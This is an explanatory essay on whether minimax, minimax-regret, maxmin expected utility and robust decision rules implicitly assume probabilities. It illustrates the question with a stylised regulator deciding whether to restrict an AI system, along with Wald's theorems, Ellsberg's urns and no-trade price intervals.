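# Do maxmin, minimax-regret and robust decision rules escape implicit probabilities?

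## What does it mean for a choice to imply a probability?

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. Under its standard rule, the chooser scores each outcome by how good or bad it would be, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Since the 1940s, statisticians, economists and engineers have proposed other rules for cases where nobody can supply the probabilities. Under minimax, the best known of these, the chooser compares only the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

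An implied probability is how likely an event would have to be for somebody's choice to come out best under the standard rule. An observer can calculate it from the choice even if the person chose by minimax. People have long disputed whether it tells us anything about that person.

*I don't know*, a short text on the AI safety research forum Alignment Forum, argues that doing nothing and refusing to choose are themselves choices, and that "by your choices, you implicitly take bets at some odds". On this view, a government that puts off a decision about a new technology has already bet that the technology is safe enough to leave alone.

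The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, who developed info-gap analysis, disagrees. In *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences* (2011), he argues that people can reason well about uncertainty without any probabilistic premise, and he traces the debate back to the 1920s. John Maynard Keynes treated subjective probability as fundamental, and Rudolf Carnap held that all inductive reasoning is reasoning in terms of probability. By contrast, the economist Frank Knight thought most business decisions were too unique for statistics to guide, and the statistician Abraham Wald wrote in 1945 that in most applications one cannot even postulate that a prior probability distribution exists.

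Governments now face this question over artificial intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cite a late-2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" (a forecaster with training and a strong record) put it at 0.38%. The expert at the 75th percentile answered 12%, at least a hundred times the answer of the superforecaster at the 25th. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not build policy on such numbers, and should prefer policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If *I don't know* is right, a government that takes this advice still bets on AI at some odds, which it has not worked out.

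In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a similar worry about the advice of specialists in deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model or the probabilities. These specialists recommend "robust" policies, which do reasonably well across many possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this advice sounds sensible only because it implicitly relies on the probabilities it is supposed to do without, but they think there may be an answer.

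### Terms and rules

A state is one way the world might be, and exactly one state is true. A menu is the set of options available to the chooser. Each option has a loss in each state, which measures everything the chooser dislikes about the outcome, on a scale where 20 is twice as bad as 10. Economists usually use utility, which is loss with the sign reversed. A prior assigns a probability to each state. An option's expected loss under a prior is its average loss across the states, weighted by their probabilities.

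People who cannot settle on one prior can use a credal set, which is the set of priors they treat as admissible, such as all those that put the probability of some danger between 2% and 20%. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) explains that such sets are attractive because people who must give a single number cannot express that they have no evidence for any particular number. Economists associate this complaint with Ellsberg's urn, a betting problem in which many people make choices that no single prior can fit.

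These are the rules at issue:

- Minimax: choose the option whose worst cost is smallest.
- Maxmin expected utility: choose the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest.
- Minimax regret: choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the option's cost in a state minus the cost of the best option on the menu in that state.
- The Hurwicz rule: score each option by a weighted average of its worst and its best result, and choose the best score.
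- E-admissibility and maximality: permit any option that is best under at least one prior in the credal set, or, more loosely, any option that no single rival beats under all of them.
- Info-gap analysis: fix the worst outcome that would still be acceptable, and prefer the option that guarantees it over the largest set of possibilities.
- Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND research organisation: simulate the options in a great many futures and look for one with small regret in a wide range of them.

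### Two options and a break-even point

Suppose an AI system is either safe or dangerous, and a regulator can proceed with it or restrict it. Proceeding leads to no loss if the system is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Restricting it leads to a loss of 10 either way.

| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 |

If the system is dangerous with probability *p*, the expected cost of Proceed is (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 100, or 100*p*. The expected cost of Restrict is 10 for any *p*. The two are equal when 100*p* = 10, so the break-even probability is 10%. Restrict has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 10%, and Proceed does when *p* is below it.

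A rationalising prior is one under which the chosen option has the lowest expected cost on the menu. The implied interval for a state is the range of that state's probability across all rationalising priors. For danger, this interval is 10% to 100% if a regulator restricts and 0 to 10% if the regulator proceeds.

The same sums show why the choice can be described as a bet. A regulator who restricts the system gives up 10 for certain to avoid losing 100 if it is dangerous. Compared with proceeding, she ends up 90 ahead if the system is dangerous and 10 behind if it is safe. She is therefore betting on danger at odds of 9 to 1, which are fair to someone who puts the chance of danger at 10% and generous to anyone who puts it higher.

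Fields outside AI use the same reasoning. Meteorologists use the calculation to work out what a forecast is worth. If a precaution costs *C* and averts a loss of *L*, it is worth taking once the probability of bad weather exceeds *C*/*L*. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, considers a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. It derives a "testing" threshold, below which the physician should withhold treatment, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which she should treat without testing. Ordering the test therefore implies a probability of disease in the interval between the two thresholds. If a test were so risky or inaccurate that the testing threshold exceeded the test-treatment threshold, no probability of disease would make testing the best option, and the interval implied by ordering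 it would be empty.

The regulator's costs are invented round numbers. The example also assumes that neither option changes which state is true. "Dangerous" describes the system itself, and Restrict prevents the harm without making the system any safer. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay described the problem that arises if the state is "catastrophe happens" instead. Someone who is sure that people would deflect any incoming asteroid could put the chance of an asteroid catastrophe near zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody need prepare, because the low figure depends on the preparation. For asteroids, one can at least ask what would happen if nobody did anything. The commenter doubted that AI has such a baseline, since companies work on controllability as part of making a product that people will buy. This is a serious difficulty for real estimates, which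 the example avoids by assumption.

### Three claims in one word

People who say that a choice "implies" a probability may mean any of three things. They may mean that some prior would justify the choice, that the choice rules out every prior outside some interval, or that the chooser actually holds a probability inside that interval.

A choice can fit a probability that the chooser does not believe. Suppose a minister thinks the chance of danger is 2%, but the law requires her to use minimax. She restricts because the worst cost is 100 for Proceed and 10 for Restrict. Any prior of 10% or more would justify her choice, but she holds none of these. An observer would compute the same interval if she had restricted because a coin landed heads.

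Ben-Haim reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that a preference for the more robust option need not assume that all the possibilities are equally likely. In the regulator's case, equal likelihood means a 50% chance of danger, which favours Restrict, but so would a chance of 11% or 90%. He then asks whether the chooser must at least believe that the true distribution is among those that favour the robust option. That belief would be sufficient. To a lesser degree, so would the belief that the true distribution is more likely than not among them, or the belief that this second belief is more likely than not correct, and so on indefinitely. No particular belief in the series is necessary, because the chooser can always rely on the next one instead.

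This seems right, but it leaves open whether the chooser needs at least one of the beliefs in the series. Ben-Haim says no, and argues from common sense. He borrows John Locke's picture of a man who would not use his legs, and sat still and perished, because he had no wings to fly. People have to act, Ben-Haim argues, and a robust choice is better than paralysis. He acknowledges that this is an appeal to plausibility, not a proof. It is also weaker than he needs, because a regulator could escape paralysis equally well by proceeding or by restricting, so the need to act does not by itself give her a reason to choose one over the other.

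The argument does not refute exclusion either. Ben-Haim stresses, correctly, that infinitely many priors would justify the robust choice, since any probability from 10% to 100% would. But there are also infinitely many below 10%, and Restrict has the higher expected cost under all of them, whatever the minister thinks about the odds and even if she has no view on them. An observer can therefore conclude that anyone who accepts these costs and wants the lowest expected cost can endorse her decision only if they put the chance of danger at 10% or more.

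The probability that a choice implies depends heavily on the assumed costs. If a dangerous system would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even point falls to 1%, and if restricting costs 40 instead of 10, it rises to 40%. If restriction averts only half the harm, so that it costs 10 when the system is safe and 60 when it is dangerous, the break-even point is 20%. An observer who sees only that the regulator restricted, and does not know what she thought was at stake, learns something about the product of probability and loss but nothing about either alone. The regulator may think danger is likely and moderately bad, or very unlikely and ruinous. The tournament figures illustrate this if, for the sake of the arithmetic, we read them as probabilities of danger. With a loss of 100, the median expert at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38% should both proceed. With a loss of 1,000, the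 expert should restrict and the superforecaster should proceed. With a loss of 10,000, the break-even point is 0.1%, and both should restrict even though their probabilities differ eightfold.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restricting who may have powerful AI could even make catastrophe worse, because it concentrates the technology in a few hands and creates single points of failure. Suppose this is right, and Restrict costs 10 if the system is safe and 110 if it is dangerous. Restrict then costs more than Proceed in both states, so no prior justifies it and the implied interval is empty.

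The interval also depends on what the observer counts as a justification. Ben-Haim asks which option is more likely to deliver a required outcome, rather than which has the lower expected cost. If the regulator requires only that the cost be 20 or less, Restrict succeeds in both states and Proceed succeeds only if the system is safe, so Restrict is more likely to succeed at any probability of danger above zero. Choosing Restrict then rules out almost no probabilities. If she requires a cost of 5 or less, Restrict cannot succeed, and Proceed is the better choice at any probability of danger below one.

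Some choices are consistent with every prior. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends "no regret" policies, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to help however AI turns out. An option that costs no more than its rivals in any state has the lowest expected cost under every prior, so the probability interval it implies runs from 0 to 100%. But the essay also advises governments to pursue, cautiously and for now, measures such as open releases of AI models and more competition between developers. Narayanan and Kapoor say these would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Such measures minimise expected cost only for someone who puts the probability of an uncontrollable system below a break-even point, which depends on costs that they maintain nobody can reliably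 quantify.

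## When is a minimax choice also the best choice under some prior?

A regulator who restricts the system under minimax makes the same choice as one who puts the chance of danger at 10% or more. This agreement reflects a general result that Abraham Wald proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). Under weak conditions, for any procedure there is another that is best under some prior and has no higher expected loss in any state. A minimax chooser can therefore consider only options that are best under some prior without raising her worst-case expected loss. But the conditions can fail when there are only a few policies to choose from.

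### A game against nature

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) treated a decision as a game between two players, an approach he took from John von Neumann. Nature picks the state and the chooser picks an option, neither knowing the other's pick, and the chooser then bears the resulting loss. Either player may pick by a lottery with known chances. The chooser's lottery over options is a randomised choice, and nature's lottery over states is a prior.

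Wald conceded that one can hardly say nature wishes to maximise the chooser's loss, and suggested only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. He discussed priors mainly because they help to prove theorems, and did not claim that the chooser has one.

Kempthorne's MIT lecture slides, *Minimax Procedures* (2016), connect minimax with priors by changing the order of play in a game between a chooser and nature. If the chooser moves first and nature then picks the worst state for her option, her best plan is minimax. If nature moves first and announces a prior, the chooser's best plan is to take the option with the lowest expected loss under that prior. Nature's best plan is then to announce the least favourable prior, the one that makes this lowest expected loss as high as possible. The chooser's expected loss is never higher when she moves second than when she moves first.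 Von Neumann proved that it is the same in either order if there are finitely many states and options and both players can use lotteries.

If the regulator knows the probability of danger *p* before choosing, her lowest expected cost is min(100*p*, 10). This rises until *p* reaches 10% and then stays at 10, so every prior from 10% to 100% is least favourable. If she chooses before *p* is set, she can guarantee a cost of 10 by restricting. Randomising would not help, because proceeding with probability *q* raises her expected cost in the dangerous state to 10 + 90*q*.

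Restrict and any one of these priors form a saddle point. Given the prior, no other option has a lower expected cost, and given Restrict, no other prior produces a higher one. Shapiro (2021), in *Topics in Stochastic Programming*, states that a saddle point exists exactly when the cost is the same whichever player moves first and each player has a best plan. When one exists, every minimax option forms a saddle point with every least favourable prior, so the minimax choice is optimal under each of those priors.

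A prior can justify the minimax choice without being least favourable. In the variant where restriction averts only half the harm, the regulator's lowest expected loss is min(100*p*, 10 + 50*p*), which keeps rising until *p* reaches 100%. Only certainty of danger is therefore least favourable, yet any prior of 20% or more would justify restricting. An observer who looked only at the least favourable prior would conclude that she acts as if danger were certain, when her choice implies only that she acts as if its probability were at least 20%.

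### The picture behind the theorem

Lecture notes from the University of Washington, *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, contain an example small enough to draw. Somebody takes one ball from one of two urns, and the chooser sees its colour and must name the urn. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1 costs 10, and the opposite mistake costs 6. There are eight ways to match answers to colours, of which four are undominated:

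| Colours for which she names urn 1 | Expected cost if it is urn 1 | Expected cost if it is urn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 |
| Green and blue | 1 | 3.6 |
| All | 0 | 6 |

We can plot each rule as a point, with its cost under urn 1 on the horizontal axis and its cost under urn 2 on the vertical axis. A lottery between two rules lies on the straight line between their points, so the rules and their lotteries fill a convex polygon, meaning one with no dents. Points further down and to the left have lower costs.

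Now take any undominated rule, at a point *a*, and consider the region of all points strictly below and to the left of *a*. No achievable point lies there, because it would dominate *a*. The region and the polygon are both convex and do not overlap, so some straight line through *a* separates them. This line cannot slope upwards, because the region stretches without limit to the left and downwards, and an upward-sloping line would cut through it. The line therefore consists of the points at which

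λ₁ × (cost in state 1) + λ₂ × (cost in state 2) = constant,

where neither weight is negative. Scale the weights to add up to 1, and they form a prior, with the left-hand side as the expected cost under it. Every point of the polygon lies on the line or on its expensive side, so no rule has a lower expected cost than *a*. With three states the line becomes a plane, and the argument works in the same way for any finite number. (The notes prove the result in three words: "See the picture!")

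A small change to the argument covers minimax. Let *v* be the smallest worst-case loss that the chooser can achieve, and consider the region where the loss is below *v* in every state. No achievable point lies in this region either, so a line separates it from the polygon, and that line gives a least favourable prior. The argument depends only on the numbers in the table, so it also works if they are regrets.

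In the urn problem, the minimax rule lies on the edge between "green" and "green and blue". The chooser names urn 1 for a green ball, urn 2 for a red one, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 for a blue one. Her expected cost is then 24/11, or about 2.2, whichever urn it was. Only the line along that edge touches the polygon at this point without cutting into it. Its slope corresponds to a probability of 6/11, or 55%, for urn 1, so the implied interval is a single number. If the chooser may not use a lottery, minimax selects the corner "green", whose worst cost is 3. Lines of many slopes touch the polygon at a corner without cutting into it, so this rule is best under any prior from 15% to 55%, not just one.

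### Infinitely many states

When there are infinitely many states, a minimax rule may not be the best choice under any single prior. Wald's general theorem then guarantees only a sequence of priors along which the rule's expected loss gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable. To get a single prior, Wald also required that losses vary continuously with the state and that the set of states be compact. Roughly, compactness means that no infinite sequence of states can run off to infinity or close in on a state missing from the set.

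In the standard example of a sequence of priors, someone estimates an unknown length from *n* measurements with normally distributed errors of variance σ², and wants a small squared error. The average of her measurements has an expected squared error of σ²/*n* whatever the true length, and no estimator has a smaller worst-case error. If she had a normal prior with variance τ², her best estimate would lie between that average and the centre of the prior, with an expected squared error of 1/(1/τ² + *n*/σ²), which is below σ²/*n*. This error approaches σ²/*n* as τ² grows, but reaching it would require a prior spread evenly over an infinite line, and no probability distribution is spread that way. The gap is small in practice, since a prior with 100 times the variance of the average brings the two errors within 1% of each other.

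*On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions* (Lehmann, 1952) showed that when only finitely many decisions are available, least favourable priors exist under a much weaker restriction than compactness. Governments that choose among a few policies therefore have less reason to worry that no such prior exists.

### Estimating a failure rate

The existence of a prior that fits does not make it a plausible belief. Suppose an inspector tests *n* copies of a component, *X* of them fail, and she must estimate the failure rate θ with a small squared error. Consider estimates of the form (*X* + *a*)/(*n* + 2*a*), which amount to adding *a* imaginary failures and *a* imaginary successes to the count. Each is the best estimate under a prior called Beta(*a*, *a*), which is symmetric about a failure rate of 50% and more concentrated there the larger *a* is. Its expected squared error is

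[*a*² + (*n* − 4*a*²) θ(1 − θ)] / (*n* + 2*a*)².

If *a* = √*n*/2, the term containing θ vanishes and the error is the same for every failure rate. No other estimate has a smaller average error under the Beta prior, so none has a smaller worst-case error. The minimax estimate is therefore (*X* + √*n*/2)/(*n* + √*n*), and Beta(√*n*/2, √*n*/2) is least favourable.

With 100 tests and no failures, this gives 5/110, or 4.5%, where the ordinary estimate *X*/*n* gives zero. If the component never fails, the inspector will see no failures and overestimate the rate by 4.5 percentage points. This error is the tradeoff for greater accuracy near 50%, where *X*/*n* is least accurate. The minimax estimate has the smaller expected squared error only if the true rate is between about 29% and 71%. At a true rate of 1%, its expected squared error is about 21 times that of *X*/*n*.

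Few inspectors would recognise the prior as their own. Beta(5, 5) gives a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that the failure rate is below 5%. It also changes with the number of tests she plans:

| Planned tests | Least favourable prior | Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(1, 1) | 29 points | 16.7% |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 15 points | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 5 points | 0.5% |

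An inspector learns nothing about the component when the number of tests she can run rises from 100 to 10,000, but the prior that fits her estimates becomes far more concentrated around a failure rate of one half. Other priors would justify the same estimates, but for any given number of tests they all have the same mean and standard deviation as the Beta prior, so their standard deviations also shrink as the number of tests rises.

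The prior also depends on how she scores mistakes. Kempthorne repeats the calculation with the squared error divided by θ(1 − θ), which penalises errors more heavily when the true rate is near 0 or 100%. The minimax estimate is then *X*/*n*, and the least favourable prior is uniform from 0 to 100% however many tests she plans. Her opinion of the component should not depend on how errors are scored or how many tests she plans, so in this problem the implied prior is better understood as a by-product of the rule than as her opinion.

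### Menus without lotteries

The proof with the separating line relied on lotteries to fill in the polygon. Without them the achievable set is a scatter of points, and a minimax choice may fit no prior at all. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give an example with three options and three states:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
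| *x* | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| *y* | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| *z* | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax picks *x*, whose worst cost is 4, over *y* and *z*, whose worst cost is 5. For *x* to have a lower expected cost than *z*, state A must have a probability of at least 75%. But then the expected cost of *y* is at most 1.25, while that of *x* is at least 3.75. No prior therefore makes *x* the best option, so its implied interval is empty. Anderson and Zachary direct the example at planners who assume that minimax must resemble equal weighting because it treats all scenarios alike. With equal weights, *z* has the lowest expected cost here and *x* has the highest.

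A coin toss between *y* and *z* has expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 in states A, B and C, all lower than those of *x*. If the menu included lotteries, minimax would pick this one, and it would also be a best choice under priors that give state A a probability between 29% and 50%. Only one of these priors is least favourable. It splits the probability equally between A and B and gives none to C, where the lottery's expected cost is lower.

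The empty interval depends on the scale of the losses. Anderson and Zachary note that minimax coincides with expected utility for a chooser who is sufficiently averse to risk, if she gives the worst scenarios any positive probability. Suppose the table shows money, and each extra unit lost makes the outcome twice as bad. The losses of *x* become 16, 8 and 8, those of *y* become 1, 32 and 4, and those of *z* become 32, 1 and 1. With equal probabilities, *x* is now the best choice. An observer who sees only the monetary losses cannot tell whether the chooser has no prior, or has an ordinary prior and strongly dislikes large losses.

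Planners do not always need lotteries between decisions for a minimax choice to be best under some prior. Shapiro and Kleywegt (2002), in *Minimax analysis of stochastic problems*, showed that under mild conditions, minimising the worst expected cost over a set of distributions is equivalent to minimising expected cost under one weighted mixture of them. Minimax is the case in which the set contains every distribution. Anderson and Zachary summarise the result for finitely many states as requiring that both the set of decisions and the costs be convex. Convexity of the set means that any compromise between two decisions is also available, and convexity of the costs means that a compromise never costs more than the average of the two. A compromise then does at least as well in every state as a lottery would. For infinitely many states, Shapiro adds that the set of distributions must be compact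 and the costs bounded and continuous across the states.

Suppose the regulator can set the strictness *s* of her rules anywhere from 0 to 1. The rules cause a loss of 10*s* in either state, and a dangerous system adds a loss of 100(1 − *s*)². The total loss is greater in the dangerous state at every setting below 1, so minimax minimises the loss in that state, which gives *s* = 0.95. A regulator who minimised expected loss with a probability of danger *p* above 5% would choose *s* = 1 − 0.05/*p*, which equals 0.95 only if she is certain of danger. When her only options were Proceed and Restrict, the minimax choice also minimised expected loss for any *p* from 10% upwards, although she had the same information and followed the same rule.

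In many public decisions, a government either builds a project or does not. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers two identical projects. Each costs 3 in state A and nothing in state B if she builds it, and nothing in A and 4 in B if she does not. Building neither therefore costs 0 in A and 8 in B, building one costs 3 and 4, and building both costs 6 and 0. The minimax choice is to build one. Because its costs are halfway between those of the other two plans, it is best only if the probability of B is exactly 3/7, when all three plans have the same expected cost. If building a single project cost an extra 0.1 in each state, it would still be the minimax choice, but no prior would make it the best one.

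A defender of minimax can reply that governments seldom settle policy by tossing a coin. This is a good answer to the charge of waste, because if a minister cannot mix *y* and *z*, no option open to her dominates *x*. Option *y* costs more than *x* in state B, and *z* costs more than *x* in state A. The reply also weakens the argument from some of the theorems that derive a prior from axioms of rational choice. Many of them, Anderson and Zachary note, assume that people can rank lotteries over actions. The original theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage does not, but it requires infinitely many states. Still, the reply does not supply a prior under which *x* is the best choice. Whatever the probabilities, *y* or *z* has a lower expected cost than *x*, whether or not mixing is allowed.

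The reply is also unavailable when the options cannot be split, as when a government decides whether to ratify a treaty. A health ministry, by contrast, could introduce *y* in half its districts and *z* in the other half, and if costs scale with the share, it would pay 2.5, 2.5 or 1 for certain.

A minister who is free to toss a coin may still not want to, because the toss will leave her with either *y* or *z*, and she may have to pay 5. The figure of 2.5 is an average over the two results of the toss, which is how lotteries are valued in Wald's game. If she cares about the largest bill she could receive, she will prefer *x*, which never costs more than 4. Her reason is coherent, but the usual argument for minimax, that nobody knows the odds, does not support it, because everyone knows the odds of a coin toss.

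## Which probabilities does maxmin expected utility act on?

In Wald's game, nature may pick any prior, including one that makes the worst state certain. A remote danger can therefore weigh as heavily as a likely one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave nature less freedom. Under their rule, which reached a journal in 1989, nature has to pick from the chooser's credal set *C*, and the chooser takes the option *f* with the highest value of

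*V*(*f*) = min over all *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)],

where *u* is utility and E*ₚ* is the expected value under the prior *P*. If *C* contains only one prior, this is ordinary expected utility.

### Ellsberg's urns

A thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) motivated maxmin expected utility. In the version that Gilboa and Schmeidler use, urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the number of each is unknown. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if she is right. Many people do not care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

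Each of these preferences fits many priors on its own. Someone who prefers black from A to black from B could think that black has a probability below 50% in urn B, and someone who prefers red from A to red from B could think that black has a probability above 50% there. But no prior fits both preferences. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, "even approximately or qualitatively", although the people who make them are following a simple rule.

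Her indifference between the colours in urn B also does not show that she thinks black has a probability of 50%. Ellsberg made this point about a coin. Someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and on tails gives them equal probabilities if she gives them any, but she might be indifferent only because she follows a minimax rule and the two bets have the same worst outcome.

Maxmin expected utility fits the whole pattern. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to her, and her credal set contains every probability of black in urn B from 30% to 70%. She values a bet on black at 30, using the lowest probability of black, and a bet on red at 30, using the highest probability of black. Either bet on urn A is worth 50 to her.

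### The two axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler started from a person's preferences among options and asked which conditions on those preferences would make her choose as if she had a set of priors. They did not assume that she actually has one. Most of their conditions also hold for expected utility. The two distinctive ones concern mixtures. A mixture of two options gives, in each state, a lottery between what those options would give in that state.

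The first is uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between two options, she must like any mixture of them at least as much as either one. An even mixture of the two bets on urn B gives a 50% chance of the prize whichever ball comes out, so the unknown proportion no longer matters. The person above values each bet alone at 30 but the mixture at 50.

The second, certainty independence, is a weaker version of an axiom behind expected utility. Under the original axiom, if she prefers *f* to *g*, she must still prefer *f* after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Ellsberg's chooser violates this. She prefers black from A, which gives her a 50% chance of the prize, to black from B, which gives her at worst 30%. Now mix each bet evenly with red from B. Red from B doesn't hedge black from A, so that mixture gives her at worst a 40% chance (half of 50% plus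 half of 30%). But it hedges black from B completely, so she now prefers that mixture, which gives her a 50% chance whatever B contains.

Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require the ranking to hold only when the third option has the same result in every state, because such an option cannot hedge anything. They also thought the weaker axiom more appealing because people can picture a mixture with a constant option more easily than one with an arbitrary gamble.

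A person who satisfies these axioms and the standard ones chooses as if she maximised the formula above for some credal set. The proof uses the same separation argument that produced priors for minimax. For each option, it finds a prior under which that option's expected utility equals the value she puts on it, and every other option's expected utility is at least the value she puts on it. The credal set consists of all these priors and their weighted averages. Unless she is indifferent between all options, only one closed and convex set represents her choices in this way.

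The regulator's choices don't fully reveal her beliefs. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Maxmin weighted expected utility*, recall the well-known result that a set of priors and its convex hull (the set with all the gaps filled in) lead to the same choices. Suppose one adviser tells her that the chance of danger is 1%, another says 15%, and she is sure that one of them is exactly right. She will make the same choices as if she also considered every figure in between possible.

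Both axioms are open to doubt. Hill notes that if the urns held balls of ten possible colours instead of two, people would tend to bet on the unknown urn, contrary to uncertainty aversion. If that preference is reasonable, maxmin expected utility is too pessimistic to be a general standard. Certainty independence means that a regulator's credal set does not change with the stakes. If she admits probabilities from 1% to 15% when a dangerous system would cause a loss of 100, she must admit the same range when the loss would be 10,000. It is not strange to become more cautious as the possible disaster grows, but doing so breaks the axiom.

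### One chooser, several probabilities

Suppose the regulator's credal set for danger runs from 1% to 15%. The table shows how she values four options, with losses as negative numbers.

| Option | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Worst probability of danger | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | −100 | 15% | −15 |
| Restrict | −10 | −10 | any | −10 |
| Ticket that pays if safe | 100 | 0 | 15% | 85 |
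| Ticket that pays if dangerous | 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 |

She restricts, since −10 is better than −15. She values Proceed and the "safe" ticket as if danger had a probability of 15%, and the "dangerous" ticket as if it had a probability of 1%. The two tickets together are certain to pay 100, but their separate values add up to only 86. The difference of 14 reflects the 14-percentage-point width of her credal set. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues describe this use of a different belief for each prospect as central to how economists model ambiguity, though they consider maxmin restrictive because it always selects the worst belief.

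An observer who sees her restrict learns little about the set. If she had been maximising expected utility, her choice would have ruled out every probability of danger below 10%. For a maxmin chooser, it shows only that the upper limit of her set is at least 10%, and the lower limit could be 9% or zero. In this case, most of the probabilities she admits are below 10% and favour Proceed. The observer would have learned more if she had proceeded, because even her highest probability of danger could not exceed 10%.

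Varying the cost of restricting would not reveal the lower limit. She would restrict until the cost reached 15 and then switch, as would somebody who believed that danger had a probability of 15%. The two behave identically on any menu where every option costs at least as much in the dangerous state as in the safe one, and most menus that a safety regulator considers are probably of this kind. On these menus, maxmin expected utility uses a single probability of danger, the highest she admits. The two could differ only if the menu included an option that costs less in the dangerous state than in the safe one.

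### Buying and selling prices

The "dangerous" ticket is such an option. Suppose the regulator has restricted the system, so danger no longer affects her costs, and someone offers her the ticket at a price *c*. If danger has probability *p*, she gains 100*p* − *c* on average by buying. Her worst prior is 1%, so she buys only if *c* is at most 1. If she could instead issue the ticket, collecting *c* and paying out 100 if the system is dangerous, she would gain *c* − 100*p* on average. Her worst prior would then be 15%, so she would sell only if *c* is at least 15. These two prices, divided by 100, are the lowest and highest probabilities of danger in her credal set.

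At prices between 1 and 15, the regulator neither buys nor sells the bet. A person with a single prior would refuse to do either at a price of 5 only if she put the probability at exactly 5%, and at a price of 12 only if she put it at exactly 12%. The regulator refuses at both prices, so no single prior is consistent with her choices.

Dow and Werlang, in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, showed that this happens in asset markets. An uncertainty-averse investor neither buys an asset nor sells it short over a range of prices, whereas under expected utility there is exactly one such price. They used a related theory, in which a person weights events by numbers that need not add up to one. If these weights satisfy a convexity condition, the theory amounts to maxmin over a particular credal set.

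*The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) repeats a small example. An asset pays 1 in a low state and 3 in a high one, and the investor gives these states minimum probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, so the high state's probability is between 0.4 and 0.7. The lowest expected payoff is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 and the highest is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, so she buys below 1.8, sells short above 2.4 and otherwise doesn't trade. The result also holds for risk-averse investors, because they can trade amounts small enough that risk hardly matters.

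All this assumes that she starts with no stake in the event, just as Dow and Werlang's theorem assumes that the investor's initial wealth is certain. Suppose instead that the regulator has proceeded and will lose 100 if the system is dangerous. Without a ticket, her position is worth −15. If she buys one for *c*, she loses exactly *c* in either state, so she will buy at any price up to 15. An observer who thought she had no other stake would mistake 15%, the top of her range, for the bottom. If she already owned a ticket and had no other stake, she would sell it for anything above 1, not 15, because selling it would remove her exposure.

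This assumption is demanding both for companies and for governments, which can seldom be indifferent to whether a technology is dangerous. For example, a developer that buys insurance against a disaster it would have to pay for reveals something about its highest probability of disaster but nothing about its lowest.

A gap between buying and selling prices does not prove that an investor follows the maxmin rule. Chateauneuf and Ventura show that, if the investor is not risk-seeking, the gap arises under a condition weaker than convexity: the weights of an event and its opposite never add up to more than one. Fees or a suspicion that the other party knows more can also produce a gap.

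### Recovering the whole set

Two prices determine the credal set when there are only two states. With more states, an observer needs a general method, preferably one that does not assume the person is averse to uncertainty. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, drop Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom and keep the others. They say that a person *unambiguously* prefers *f* to *g* if she prefers *f* and would still do so after both were mixed with any third option in any proportion. The original independence axiom requires all preferences to survive such mixing, whereas this definition picks out the ones that do.

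The regulator's preference for Restrict over Proceed fails the test. Suppose a third option costs 100 if the system is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. An even mixture of this option with Proceed costs 50 in both states. An even mixture with Restrict costs 55 if the system is safe and 5 if it is dangerous, which comes to 54.5 at her worst prior for that mixture, 1%, so she now prefers the mixture with Proceed. No third option could reverse her preference for Restrict if restricting cost less than 1, or her preference for Proceed if it cost more than 15. The test therefore gives the same two limits as the prices did.

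Ghirardato and colleagues prove that there is always a set of priors such that the person unambiguously prefers *f* to *g* exactly when *f* has at least as much expected utility as *g* under every prior in the set. For a maxmin chooser, this is the set that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived.

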